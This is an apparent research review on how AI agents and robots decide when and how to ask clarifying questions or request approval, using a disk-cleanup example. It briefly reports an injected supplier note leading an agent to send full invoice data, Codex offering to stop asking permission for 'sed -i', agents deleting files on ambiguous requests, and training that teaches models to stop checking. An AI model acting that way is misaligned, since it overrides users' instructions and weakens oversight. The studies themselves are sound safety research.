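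Suppose the agent on the laptop thinks its owner is equally likely to be a hoarder, who wants to keep old photographs, or a minimalist, who would rather have the space. It is considering two questions:

- Question A is whether to delete files older than 35 months or older than 36 months. Hoarders and minimalists would both choose at random.
- Question B is whether to keep the photographs or delete them to free some space. A hoarder would say "keep" 95% of the time, and a minimalist would say "delete" 95% of the time.

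| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of weight removed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent's uncertainty | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Owner's uncertainty | 1 bit | 0.29 bits |
| Information gain | 0 bits | 0.71 bits |

Volume removal rates the two questions equally, even though the agent would learn nothing from any answer to question A. If the owner answers "keep" to question B, the agent can conclude that the owner is 19 times as likely to be a hoarder as a minimalist.

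To estimate the owner's uncertainty, the agent needs a model of how people choose. Bıyık's group use the same formula as DROPJ's reward model. Under this formula, people choose more reliably when the options differ more in value to them. They pick the better option 52% of the time when the difference is 0.1 and 95% of the time when it is 3.

This model covers how clear someone's preferences are, but not whether they know the relevant facts. An owner who has forgotten about the photographs might confidently tell the agent to delete the folder, and the formula would still rate the question as easy. Information gain also doesn't measure how much a preference matters. The agent could gain as many bits by learning how the owner likes folders to be named as by learning whether they would miss the photographs, though only the answer about the photographs could prevent a serious loss.

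### Testing the easier questions

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two methods with 15 people in two simulations, one of driving and one of a robot tossing objects into baskets. Another 12 people answered questions in an experiment with a real robot arm. Each participant saw 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question.

People found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In both simulations, they came across significantly fewer pairs they could not tell apart. When they later watched the behaviour the robot had learned in the simulations, they preferred the version trained with information gain. The easier questions therefore seem to have taught the robot more. However, participants had first ranked what mattered to them, to help them answer consistently, and few people do that before an agent interrupts them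 with a question.

In separate tests, simulated users gave fewer wrong answers when they could answer "about equal". The robot could also subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, and stop asking when no question's gain exceeded its penalty. One version of the penalty was lower for pairs that differed mainly in one respect, because people might find them easier to interpret.

Information gain remains standard for learning preferences, according to *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025). Researchers are still trying to make the comparisons easier. In *CRED* (2026), 25 people found a newer method's questions less mentally demanding than those of the alternatives.

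### What people like robots to ask

Some kinds of question may be easier than others, however well the robot chooses the options. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012), 18 people taught a robot called Simon to pour cereal, add salt to a salad and pour a soft drink. For the cereal, Simon asked label queries, in which it made a pouring movement and asked whether it was right. For the salt, it asked people to demonstrate the movement from an unusual starting position. For the drink, it asked feature queries, which check whether some aspect of a task matters, such as "Can I pour at different heights?"

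| Kind of query | People who found it easiest | People who found it smartest | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 10 | 3 | 3.3 seconds |
| Demonstration | 3 | 2 | 24.1 seconds |
| Feature | 5 | 13 | 7.2 seconds |

The differences in ease could be due to chance, and they may partly reflect the tasks, since each kind of query was paired with a different task. It is much clearer that people considered feature queries the smartest. Feature queries also took only about four seconds to answer, excluding people who needed to hear the question again.

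The easiest query to answer can also be the most dangerous to ask. Simon had to tip the box before anyone could say whether it was pouring correctly, so a wrong movement could spill the cereal. A feature query lets a robot learn a general rule without completing the task. The agent on the laptop might ask, "May I ever delete the only copy of a photograph?" The answer would apply to every folder, and no photograph would be at risk while the owner decided.

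People seem to like yes-or-no questions. In another experiment by Cakmak and Thomaz, 12 people learned tasks from videos and could ask any questions they wanted. About 81% of their questions had a yes-or-no form. But a yes-or-no answer can leave out conditions. One of Simon's teachers answered yes and later wrote that the answer was true only for a full box of cereal. Another couldn't answer yes or no because "it depended". Cakmak and Thomaz therefore suggest that robots should learn to understand answers like "sometimes".

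They also suggest that a robot can word a question to reveal what it expects. A question ending in "right?", for example, shows that the robot expects a yes. But this wording could also lead a tired owner to agree. It would be safer for the agent to state its assumption separately and then ask a neutral question.

Later work supports the idea that the kind of question matters. *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons) found that mental effort and ease of use differ significantly between ways of teaching a machine. It can also help if the robot starts the conversation. In *EgoAsk* (2026), people teaching a household robot about their belongings felt less need to keep checking for gaps in what they had told it when the robot asked questions than when they led the teaching. Eleven of the 18 participants ranked the EgoAsk method first. The owner of the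 laptop might never think to mention the photographs unless the agent asked.

### Short questions and focused ones

A person who already knows what they want needs only a short question. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) studies requests like "bring me a book" when several books are in view. The system calculates how much the robot would learn by asking about each of six attributes, such as colour, shape and size. If several attributes are equally informative, it picks the one people find easiest to remember, based on rankings from 1,200 people. Text and colour usually ranked high, while material and size ranked low.

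For one shelf, the system asked, "Which book would you like: the red, orange or white one?" An unrestricted language model said that there were several books, mentioned one by its subject and asked which to bring. Across 120 scenes, the system's questions led to the right object 88.5% of the time, compared with 79.4% for the unrestricted model. People also found the system's questions easier to answer.

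When the language model had to ask about one attribute but could choose which, the success rate was only 73.7%, so brevity alone was not enough. The task was also easier than it would be in a home, because the experiment tested only the first question, used scenes that one good question could settle, and assumed that the robot had seen every object. If the person wanted a blue book that the robot had missed, a question offering red, orange or white would leave out the right answer.

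Telling people what to look at can help them compare whole courses of action. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use a robot that has watched people carry a mug of coffee. If the demonstrations leave it unsure how far to stay from a person, it discards what it inferred about that distance and uses information gain to choose new comparisons. It also tells the teacher what it is unsure about and asks them to focus on that.

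In a study with 12 people, targeting the questions improved what the robot learned, as did explaining them, and doing both helped even more. The explanations also made questions easier to answer and reduced people's workload. But the researchers told the robot which feature it had failed to learn, so the study doesn't show what happens when a robot directs people's attention to the wrong thing.

Focusing a person on one feature can also hide trade-offs. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the feature the robot mentioned, and another preferred to balance everything themselves. In simulations where the robot was unsure about only one feature, its performance with explanations improved at first and then declined, because it could no longer learn from the answers how that feature compared with the others. If the agent on the laptop told its owner to think only about disk space,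 the owner might quickly and confidently give an answer that led to the loss of their photographs.

### Commands without consequences

When an agent asks for approval, people often know what they want but not what the agent is about to do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, reports that people care whether an action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), nearly all the student participants were unhappy that an agent had sent an email without showing it to them first. Some of them had not wanted interruptions while the agent searched for files, so they did not simply want more prompts.

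Many approval prompts show a command and leave people to work out its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links 105 reports of mishandled files to the user's review. In 31 of them, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do.

The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever is in the script, and the user can't find out what that is by reading the command more carefully. Longer commands can be just as hard to judge. When asked to replace one word in a file, OpenAI's programming agent Codex showed the user a script that also checked whether the file existed and searched it afterwards. It then offered to stop asking about "sed -i", which would have let it edit other files the same way without permission.

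YoloFS is a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. The agent can run a command, see which files the command created, changed or deleted, and undo any damage. The user then reviews the remaining changes. Nobody can undo the leak of a password, so YoloFS can also ask the user before an agent opens a sensitive file.

In one test, a cleanup script also deleted a project's instructions and backup files. Using YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage, as it did in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, it mistook the damage for part of the job, but the user could still have rejected the changes. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS reduced the average number of requests from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. But a program answered these requests, so the tests don't show whether a person would notice one bad deletion in a long list of changes.

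### Harmless steps that add up to harm

Even an accurate description of a single action may not be enough for a person to answer correctly. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check some invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed it to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, but sending the file would break the user's instruction to send only the totals.

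Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen that repeats this instruction word for word and shows exactly what the agent is about to send, and to whom. One statement connects the earlier steps to the result: the attachment contains data from the full invoices, and approving the request would send the attachment to the auditor. The user can open the records behind this statement, and the screen marks any missing evidence. The information comes from a separate monitoring program that tracks the source of each file's contents, because the agent's own account might be wrong.

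They tested this screen and three simpler ones with 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one screen to make 12 decisions, six of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
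| The original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising those facts around the consequence may also have helped, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment for other differences, the new screen reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log (95% interval: a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8). It did not help when the harm depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved seven of 30 harmful requests with each screen. One sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

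The screen also depends on the monitor's accuracy. In a separate test, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six. If it misses a violation, the user may see a reassuring summary of a harmful action. The volunteers saw only correct summaries, so nobody knows how often people would catch a wrong one.

### The cost of a fuller question

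A fuller question is easier to judge, but it takes longer to read and can reveal more to anyone else who sees it. Showing the owner the photographs would help them decide, but a client who could see the screen would see the photographs too. The invoice request needs more detail than the book request because the person choosing a book already knows which one they want, while the person approving the email doesn't know what is in the attachment. An agent should therefore add only the facts that the teacher lacks.

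Whether the extra reading is worthwhile depends on how often requests are harmful. With Hossain's screen, people took about 17 seconds longer per decision than with the short description, and approved about 31 fewer of every 100 harmful requests. When half of the requests are harmful, as in the experiment, preventing one harmful approval takes less than two minutes of extra reading. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, it would take about 15 hours, even if people stayed equally alert throughout. They would also refuse about 59 more harmless requests in every 1,000. Spending 15 hours might be reasonable to prevent a catastrophe, but it is far too long to spend protecting temporary files.

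## Training systems to ask few and useful questions

An agent that can word a clear question may still never ask it. When a request is ambiguous, language models often pick one interpretation and carry on, so an agent told to free some disk space may start deleting files. Telling a model to ask first does not reliably fix this. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that models prompted to clarify either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to help. Researchers have therefore tried to train models to ask well.

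### Why language models guess

Developers commonly train language models by having human raters read a conversation and rank several possible next replies. The model learns to produce replies like the ones that rank highly. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this discourages questions, because the rater never sees what happens next. In the laptop example, a rater could prefer "I've freed 40 GB" to "Do you have these photographs on another drive?" because the first reply looks like a finished job and the ranking happens before anyone looks for the photographs.

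Zhang and colleagues are only speculating, but their idea fits an earlier finding, cited in *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024), that training on human preferences is associated with fewer follow-up questions.

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose delaying the rating by one exchange. The rater answers the model's question, sees the reply that follows, and only then compares it with the replies that answered straight away. Suppose five people ask an ambiguous question about football, three of them meaning the American game and two meaning soccer. A direct answer about American football satisfies three people. Asking which game they mean might lead to the right answer for four, so asking ranks higher. If the request was already clear, both approaches satisfy everybody, and the direct answer is preferred in a tie.

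This improved a measure of answer accuracy by 4% to 5% over ordinary ratings in three small models, with simulated users doing the rating. It also made models about 3% better at judging whether to ask.

STaR-GATE, from the same year, had one language model question another that played a user with a hidden personality and tastes. For each task, GPT-4 read the user's full description and wrote an ideal reply. Andukuri and colleagues then ran ten conversations per task, kept the one that made the ideal reply most probable, and trained the questioner on the conversations they kept. After two rounds, a judge preferred its replies to the original model's on 72% of tasks. A model trained only on good questions can lose the ability to answer and just keep asking, so the researchers also trained the questioner on replies from its previous version. Because the method selects whole conversations, it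 gives useless questions in a good conversation the same credit as useful ones.

### Rewarding what an answer reveals

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) give each question its own reward. They study agents that serve simulated shop or airline customers, whose first requests leave out important details. Each time the agent uses a tool, for instance to look up an order, a second language model called the clarifier reads the result and either asks the customer one question or stays silent.

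During training, the clarifier composes several candidate questions, a simulated customer answers each one, and the training makes questions with above-average rewards more likely. The reward is

*R* = (1/*L*) × [log *P*(*G* | *x*, *Q*, *A*) − log *P*(*G* | *x*)]

*G* is a written statement of the customer's true goal, *L* is its length in tokens (words or pieces of words), *x* is the conversation so far, *Q* is the question and *A* is the answer. *P* is the probability that the clarifier itself assigns to the goal, so the reward measures how much that probability rises once the customer has answered.

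Suppose the goal is one token long and its probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The natural logarithms are −1.61 and −0.22, so the reward is 1.39. If the answer changes nothing and the probability stays at 0.2, the reward is zero, the same as if the clarifier had stayed silent. If the answer is confusing and the probability drops from 0.8 to 0.6, the reward is −0.29. For a goal of ten tokens, the same rise from 0.2 to 0.8 gives a tenth of the reward, about 0.14, so longer goals don't produce bigger rewards just because of their length.

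Bıyık's robots had to estimate a question's information gain before asking it, by averaging over the answers the person might give. Here the training program already has the goal, so it can measure the gain after the answer arrives. It can't do this with a real customer, whose goal isn't available, but by then the clarifier has learned which questions tend to be informative.

The reward doesn't penalize taking up the customer's time, so a pointless but harmless question scores the same as asking nothing. Deng and colleagues rely instead on the fact that needless questions tend to add distracting text, which lowers the goal's probability and makes the reward negative.

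They also had to make the simulated customer less helpful. If the customer explains its whole goal when asked "Can you tell me more?", the clarifier can earn high rewards without learning to ask specific questions. In their strict version, the customer gives details only when a question is specific and relevant.

The table shows how one agent performed with different clarifiers, averaged over the shop and the airline:

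| Clarifier | Tasks completed | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 0 |
| Untrained | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Trained to please a model that grades questions | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Trained on the goal's probability after the answer | 12.8% | 2.4 |
| Trained on the rise in that probability | 17.8% | 1.3 |

The fourth row shows why the subtraction matters. Without it, a clarifier gets a high reward whenever the goal was already obvious, even if its question added nothing.

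Across five agents, the trained clarifier raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3% and added only 0.3 steps per task. An untrained clarifier nearly five times as large asked twice as many questions and slightly reduced success. The gain is small, partly because the agents were weak. The agent in the table completed only 18% of tasks even when given the customer's full goal at the start, so better questions could not have helped it much more. In a separate test, success rose as the researchers allowed more questions, then levelled off or fell.

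### Learning when to ask

Li and colleagues' method, CIGAsk, changes how questions are graded during training and adds a separate reward for the decision to ask. It scores a question by comparing the probability of the right answer given the full conversation with the probability when the user's response is removed. A frozen copy of the model, which training doesn't change, estimates both probabilities. If the model being trained graded its own questions, the grades would shift as it learned. In a test, using the current model instead of the frozen copy reduced the answer score from 0.795 to 0.607 on a scale from 0 to 1.

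This score can only compare questions that the model asks. A model that never asks gets no signal that it should, so CIGAsk adds a fixed reward or penalty at the end of each conversation:

| | Model asks | Model does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Request is ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Request is clear | −0.3 | 0 |

The reward for asking is 0.6 higher than the reward for silence when a request is ambiguous, and 0.3 lower when it is clear. Before training rescales the rewards, missing a useful question therefore loses twice as much reward as asking a needless one.

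The main test uses questions about financial tables. In one example, a user asks for an operating loss carryforward, and the table gives figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model that only had instructions to clarify asked for "more context", received the same request again, and gave a wrong total. The CIGAsk model asked which period the user meant and gave the correct figure.

Each half of the reward does a different job:

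| Rewards used | Answer score | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Information gain only | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Ambiguity reward only | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The ambiguity reward makes the model ask far more often, while the information gain makes its questions more useful. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

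About three in five of the full method's questions would still be unnecessary on this dataset. Of every 1,000 requests, about 160 are ambiguous, and the model would ask questions about roughly 140 of those and 218 of the 840 clear ones. That may be acceptable in a short chat about a table, but an owner who gets questions like this all day would soon stop reading them.

CIGAsk also needs someone to label each training request as ambiguous or clear. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) avoids this by giving the same request to several language models. If their answers fall into groups with different meanings, the request probably leaves something out. Another model then checks whether the request lacks essential information, and a further model settles any conflict. This second check is important because models with similar training can share an assumption. If they all assume old backups are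 junk, they will agree to delete the folder, and a dangerous request will look clear.

### Questions that users can answer

A question about the right information still fails if the user doesn't have that information. *Asking What Matters*, by Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), trains a model called CLARITI to take this into account. CLARITI asks questions about bug reports before a programming agent tries to fix the bugs.

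The researchers first measured how much missing information affects the agent's performance. They identified the kinds of information in each of 500 real reports, then had GPT-5 rewrite the reports with some kinds left out. In a sample of 700 incomplete reports, the agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

They then estimated how much each kind of information contributed to success, using Shapley values, a method for dividing credit among factors that work together. Error information, such as the message a program displays when it crashes, scored highest, at 0.183. Details of how to implement the fix scored 0.098, and a description of the correct behaviour scored 0.057. This makes sense, because an error message often names the file where the fault lies. But the margins of error overlap, so the ranking is provisional.

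The paper contradicts itself about which kind of information people leave out most often, giving error information in one place and expected behaviour in another. This weakens its argument that the most common omissions are not the most damaging ones, because if the first version is right, error information is both the most often omitted and the most damaging to omit.

Next, the researchers compared questions that the complete report could answer with questions that it couldn't. Four features distinguished the answerable ones:

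| Feature | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for evidence the user can share | "Share the stack trace" | "What is the middleware execution order?" |
| Asks for a precise value | "Which Python version?" | "What is the optimal version?" |
| Asks for something small | "Provide a 10-line script demonstrating this" | "Describe your entire architecture" |
| Asks for something the user can do or see | "Run pytest -v and share output" | "What would happen if you refactored?" |

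Complete reports are an imperfect guide to what people know, because the writer might have been able to answer some of the "unanswerable" questions if asked.

The researchers turned these findings into four rewards, which CLARITI earns for a whole set of questions:

1. Few of the questions ask for something the report already contains.
2. Few of them resemble each other or the questions CLARITI asks about other reports.
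3. The complete report can answer many of them.
4. They ask for the kinds of information that contribute most to success.

The final reward is the average of the four stage rewards, but a set of questions that fails at one stage gets no reward from the later ones. This order prevents some easy ways of cheating. For example, a user can always answer a question whose answer is already in the report, so without the first stage CLARITI could pass the third by asking for information it had just read.

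The researchers tested the result on 250 incomplete reports:

| Who asked the questions | Faults fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| CLARITI before training with rewards | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| CLARITI without the third reward | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI without the fourth reward | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but with the complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

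CLARITI matched GPT-5, a far more capable model, at fixing faults while asking 41% fewer questions. It fixed three more of the 250 faults than GPT-5 did, which is too small a difference to call it better. It asked for error information in 26% of its questions, compared with 10% of GPT-5's.

Even so, only about 37% of the questions from either model were answerable, or roughly one of the three that CLARITI asks. A real user would have to read the other two and say they didn't know. Removing the third reward lowered the answerable share only to 34%, yet nearly all the benefit of asking disappeared. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions mislead the agent by filling its context with useless text, but such a small change seems unlikely to explain the whole loss.

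In one case, GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions and CLARITI asked none. The researchers count CLARITI's choice as good judgment, and it may be for a software fault. But in the laptop example, an agent that has no answerable question about the photographs should leave them alone, and CLARITI's rewards don't train it to do that.

### Training with users who lose patience

Real users can stop answering at any time. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) tested whether training should prepare an assistant for this. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each and gave the assistant a short request based on the rest. The assistant questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, then wrote its own description. Its reward was the share of hidden details it recovered.

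One version of the assistant trained with patient users, who answered one question for each hidden detail. The other trained with impatient users, who stopped at a random point, with stopping more likely as the conversation went on. On average, they would answer about two thirds of the questions.

With patient users, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the hidden details, the model trained with patient users recovered 78.2%, and the model trained with impatient users recovered 76.4%. When the models could not ask questions, all three recovered between 13% and 19%, so training had improved their questions rather than their guesses.

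The researchers expected training with impatient users to teach the assistant to ask its most valuable questions first, but they found no clear sign of this. Even with impatient users, the version trained with such users recovered 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for the version trained with patient users.

More worryingly, the assistants did worse when they could decide for themselves when to stop. Both trained versions usually asked fewer questions than there were hidden details, by as many as 4.8 on average, and they recovered between 7 and 13 percentage points less than when the researchers set the number. This is probably because the assistants never chose the number of questions during training, so they had no practice in judging when they knew enough. In a photograph, stopping too early leads to a wrong colour or a missing cat, but an agent working on the laptop may stop before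 it has asked about the photographs.

The study also includes the best evidence in this area from real people. Seventy-six participants tried to reproduce photographs with both the untrained assistant and the patient-trained one, and could stop answering questions at any time. With the trained assistant, they got closer to the target photograph, answered an average of 2.8 questions instead of 4.9, and finished in about seven minutes instead of nine.

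But each question was about 21 words longer, and each answer about 17 words longer. The training set-up fixed the number of questions and the reward ignored their length, so the assistant had an incentive to put more into each one. Participants read and wrote more text overall in less time, but the study did not measure how tiring they found it. They could also see the target photograph throughout, so they always knew the answers. Someone trying to remember what is in an old folder rarely does.

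### Remembering how someone wants to be asked

Training can teach a model how much questioning most people will tolerate, but individuals differ. One owner may want to be asked before every deletion, while another may want to be asked only about family files. An agent that works with the same person for months could learn that person's preferences instead of repeating the same questions.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, built a benchmark called MemPABench to test whether agents learn how each user wants them to behave. It has four simulated users, based on characters from two television comedies and renamed so that a model can't recognise them. Each has 14 preferences about the agent's behaviour, such as how much it may do on its own and how it should request missing information. A preference can differ between work and personal life. The agent goes through 99 sessions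 with each user over four simulated months, during which five preferences change. The users reveal their preferences only by reacting to what the agent does.

The agent must later choose the right setting in new situations. Random choices would be right 45.2% of the time, and agents with no memory were right 49.6% of the time. Agents with any of three memory systems that search past conversations for relevant passages did no better than agents with no memory. The simplest system, which keeps a running summary in a file that the agent always reads, was the only one that helped, raising accuracy to 59.2%.

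The searches failed because they looked for text that resembled the current task. They found the user's earlier requests, but not how the user had wanted the agent to behave. Among the sampled inputs, the search systems supplied a relevant preference in only 7 of 334, while the file did so in 60 of 111. In one case, all the systems had stored a user's objection to a reminder, but none of the searches retrieved it.

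The file also led agents to apply preferences where they didn't belong. When a user had different preferences at work and at home, agents with the file got both right only 14.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% for agents with no memory. This could be dangerous on the laptop. If the owner lets the agent delete old work drafts without asking, it may also delete family photographs without asking.

Agents also had trouble adapting when users changed their minds. With the file, they chose correctly both before and after a change only 25.4% of the time. People often become more cautious after an accident, so an agent that misses this change could repeat the mistake that caused the accident.

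When the researchers told agents the right preference setting, the agents nearly always selected it but didn't always act on it. For the five hardest settings, a judge considered the agents' behaviour good enough after only 60% of these correct choices, compared with 95% for the rest. Two of the five were about how to gather missing information. For those two, the agents mostly asked too little and acted on assumptions, a habit that the training methods try to correct.

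### Users who never tire

In all of these training methods, another language model plays the user or the training data supply the answer. Simulated users know the truth or can look it up, and they don't misremember it. They also don't take offence or get careless after many questions, as the permission studies suggest people do. The impatient users in the photograph study do stop, but when they stop doesn't depend on how good or annoying the questions are. MemPABench's users can grow more insistent when they have to repeat a correction, but the benchmark tests agents and doesn't train them.

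Given a free choice, the trained assistant asked simulated users more questions than the untrained one did, but real participants answered fewer of its questions. M R and colleagues suggest that people stop answering once they feel they have said enough, which their model of impatience leaves out.

None of the information-gain rewards accounts for what a question reveals or how it affects the person who reads it. A question that gets someone to disclose an illness receives the same reward as a harmless one if both make the right answer equally clear. The models in these experiments were also small, and larger ones may respond differently to the same training.

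The tasks pose another problem. A mistake in them usually means a wrong figure, a failed repair or an inaccurate picture, so it makes sense to penalize questions. *Ask or Answer* (2026), which trains a model to respond to health misinformation, penalizes each question more heavily as the conversation goes on, so the expected improvement has to be bigger to justify a later question. But the most important question may come late, for instance if the agent finds the photographs only after asking about several other folders.

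Even a small fixed penalty for asking can stop an agent from asking the one question that matters. Suppose an agent earns 1 for clearing a folder correctly, minus 0.05 if it asks first. If it doesn't ask, it loses irreplaceable files 1% of the time, for a reward of −2. Asking every time earns an average of 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, and never asking earns 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97. The agent will learn not to ask, and its average reward will be high despite the lost files.

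### Giving rare disasters more weight

Raising the penalty for losing the files from 2 to 10 lowers the reward for never asking to 0.89, so asking scores higher. But Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *TAP* that larger penalties barely work with GRPO, a popular training method that CIGAsk and CLARITI also use.

GRPO has a model attempt the same task several times, then scores each attempt by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. Suppose one of ten attempts ends in disaster and the other nine earn nearly the same reward. That attempt scores about −3 whether the penalty is 10 or 80, because a larger penalty also increases the standard deviation. Now suppose nothing goes wrong in another group, and the model asks first in half of the attempts. The small deduction for asking is the only difference, so the attempts with a question score −1 and the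 others score +1. Since disasters are rare, most groups are like this, and the model learns to stop asking.

Dong's team compare a check to an insurance premium, which people willingly pay even though it lowers their average wealth. Their method, TAP, gives the worst attempts most of the weight. If *z<sub>i</sub>* is attempt *i*'s GRPO score and there are *G* attempts, the new score is

1 − *G* × *e*<sup>−2*z<sub>i</sub>*</sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *e*<sup>−2*z<sub>j</sub>*</sup>

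In the example, the disaster now scores about −8.9, while a needless question still scores about −1.

The researchers tested TAP on 1,295 tasks in which the user asks for something harmless but a hidden hazard sometimes makes it disastrous to act without checking. The hazard is present about 12% of the time. The table shows how often three models caused harm when it was:

| Model | Untrained | Told to be careful | GRPO | GRPO with penalties × 8 | TAP |
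|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6% | 85.5% | 99.7% | 94.3% | 66.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 84.8% | 80.0% | 99.3% | 94.8% | 81.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78.9% | 70.5% | 99.0% | 95.9% | 56.9% |

Ordinary training made every model more dangerous, while TAP made every model safer than it was before training. With TAP, the models completed at least 94% of tasks when there was no hazard, so they were not simply refusing to act. But they still caused harm in most of the hazardous cases, and for OLMo, a plain instruction to be careful worked slightly better than TAP.

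TAP comes closest to weighting questions by the harm at stake, though it rewards whole attempts rather than individual questions, and many of its checks consult a tool instead of a person. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) values each question by the reward the agent expects if it acts on the answer, minus the burden of asking and answering. This could distinguish a question about photographs from one about folder names, even if both reduce uncertainty by the same amount. However, the method calculates this value when the agent is deciding what to do, rather than during training. It also relies on a language model to estimate the rewards, so it will undervalue the question about photographs if the model's estimate doesn't reflect that they are irreplaceable.

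On a second set of tasks, TAP reduced Qwen's rate of harm from 31.2% to zero by making it ask for permission almost every time. Only one task in ten was hazardous, so about nine in ten requests were unnecessary. The permission step worked perfectly in the experiment, but if the person giving permission were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, who refused fewer than 14% of dangerous commands, most of the harm could return.

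TAP also uses the same degree of caution for every task, and Dong and colleagues leave varying it by user or task to later work. With a single setting, an agent that asks often enough to protect the photographs will probably also ask too often about temporary files.

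## Deciding whether to act, ask or hold back

To protect the photographs without asking about every temporary file, an agent has to weigh what it could lose by acting against what it would cost to ask. A simple rule does this with six quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the action is harmful.
- *L* is the loss if it is harmful.
- *b* is the benefit if it is harmless.
- *r* is the chance that the teacher stops a harmful action.
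- *c* is the cost of the teacher's attention.
- *h* is the expected harm of the question itself, for example from revealing a secret.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act | (1 − *p*)*b* − *pL* |
| Hold back | 0 |
| Ask | (1 − *p*)*b* − *p*(1 − *r*)*L* − *c* − *h* |

The last line assumes that the teacher always approves harmless actions.

Suppose there is a 2% chance (*p* = 0.02) that the backup folder on the laptop holds the only copies of the photographs. Losing them would be 1,000 times as bad as having to answer one question (*L* = 1,000, *c* = 1), and the extra disk space is worth answering five questions (*b* = 5). For now, *h* is 0. Deleting the folder without asking is worth 0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −15.1. Asking an owner who never misses a harmful action is worth 4.9 − 1 = 3.9, so the agent should ask.

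If the owner refuses a harmful action with probability *r*, asking is worth 3.9 − 20 × (1 − *r*), which is positive only if *r* is more than about 0.8. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the owner is no more careful than they were, asking is worth −13.4, which is slightly better than deleting the folder without asking but much worse than leaving it alone.

Better wording alone may not fix this. With the best approval screen Hossain's team tested, people stopped about 76% of harmful requests and approved about 86% of harmless ones. At those rates, asking about the folder is worth −1.6.

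Asking is even less attractive when the question itself can do harm. Suppose the owner is sharing the screen with a client, and the question has a 1% chance of causing a harmful disclosure. If the disclosure would be as bad as answering 200 questions, *h* is 2. Asking an owner who never makes a mistake is then worth only 1.9, and the owner must stop more than 90% of harmful actions for asking to be better than holding back. If the disclosure would be as bad as 500 questions, *h* is 5 and asking even a perfect owner is worth −1.1, so the agent should leave the folder alone until the call ends.

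Making the action easy to undo can remove the need to ask. If the agent can move the folder to other storage, a mistake might take the owner only a little time to fix, so that *L* is 10 instead of 1,000. Acting is then worth 4.9 − 0.2 = 4.7, which is more than asking is worth, even if the owner always answers correctly.

### How the choice depends on the risk

The table shows the best choice at different levels of risk, keeping the other numbers the same and *h* at 0.

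| Harmful actions the owner stops | Act if the risk is | Ask if the risk is | Hold back if the risk is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Below 0.1% | 0.1% to 80% | Above 80% |
| 90% | Below 0.11% | 0.11% to 3.8% | Above 3.8% |
| 50% | Below 0.2% | 0.2% to 0.8% | Above 0.8% |
| 13.6% | Below 0.5% | Never | Above 0.5% |

As the owner becomes less reliable, the range in which asking is best shrinks from both ends. In this example, an owner who stops fewer than about 20% of harmful actions is never worth asking.

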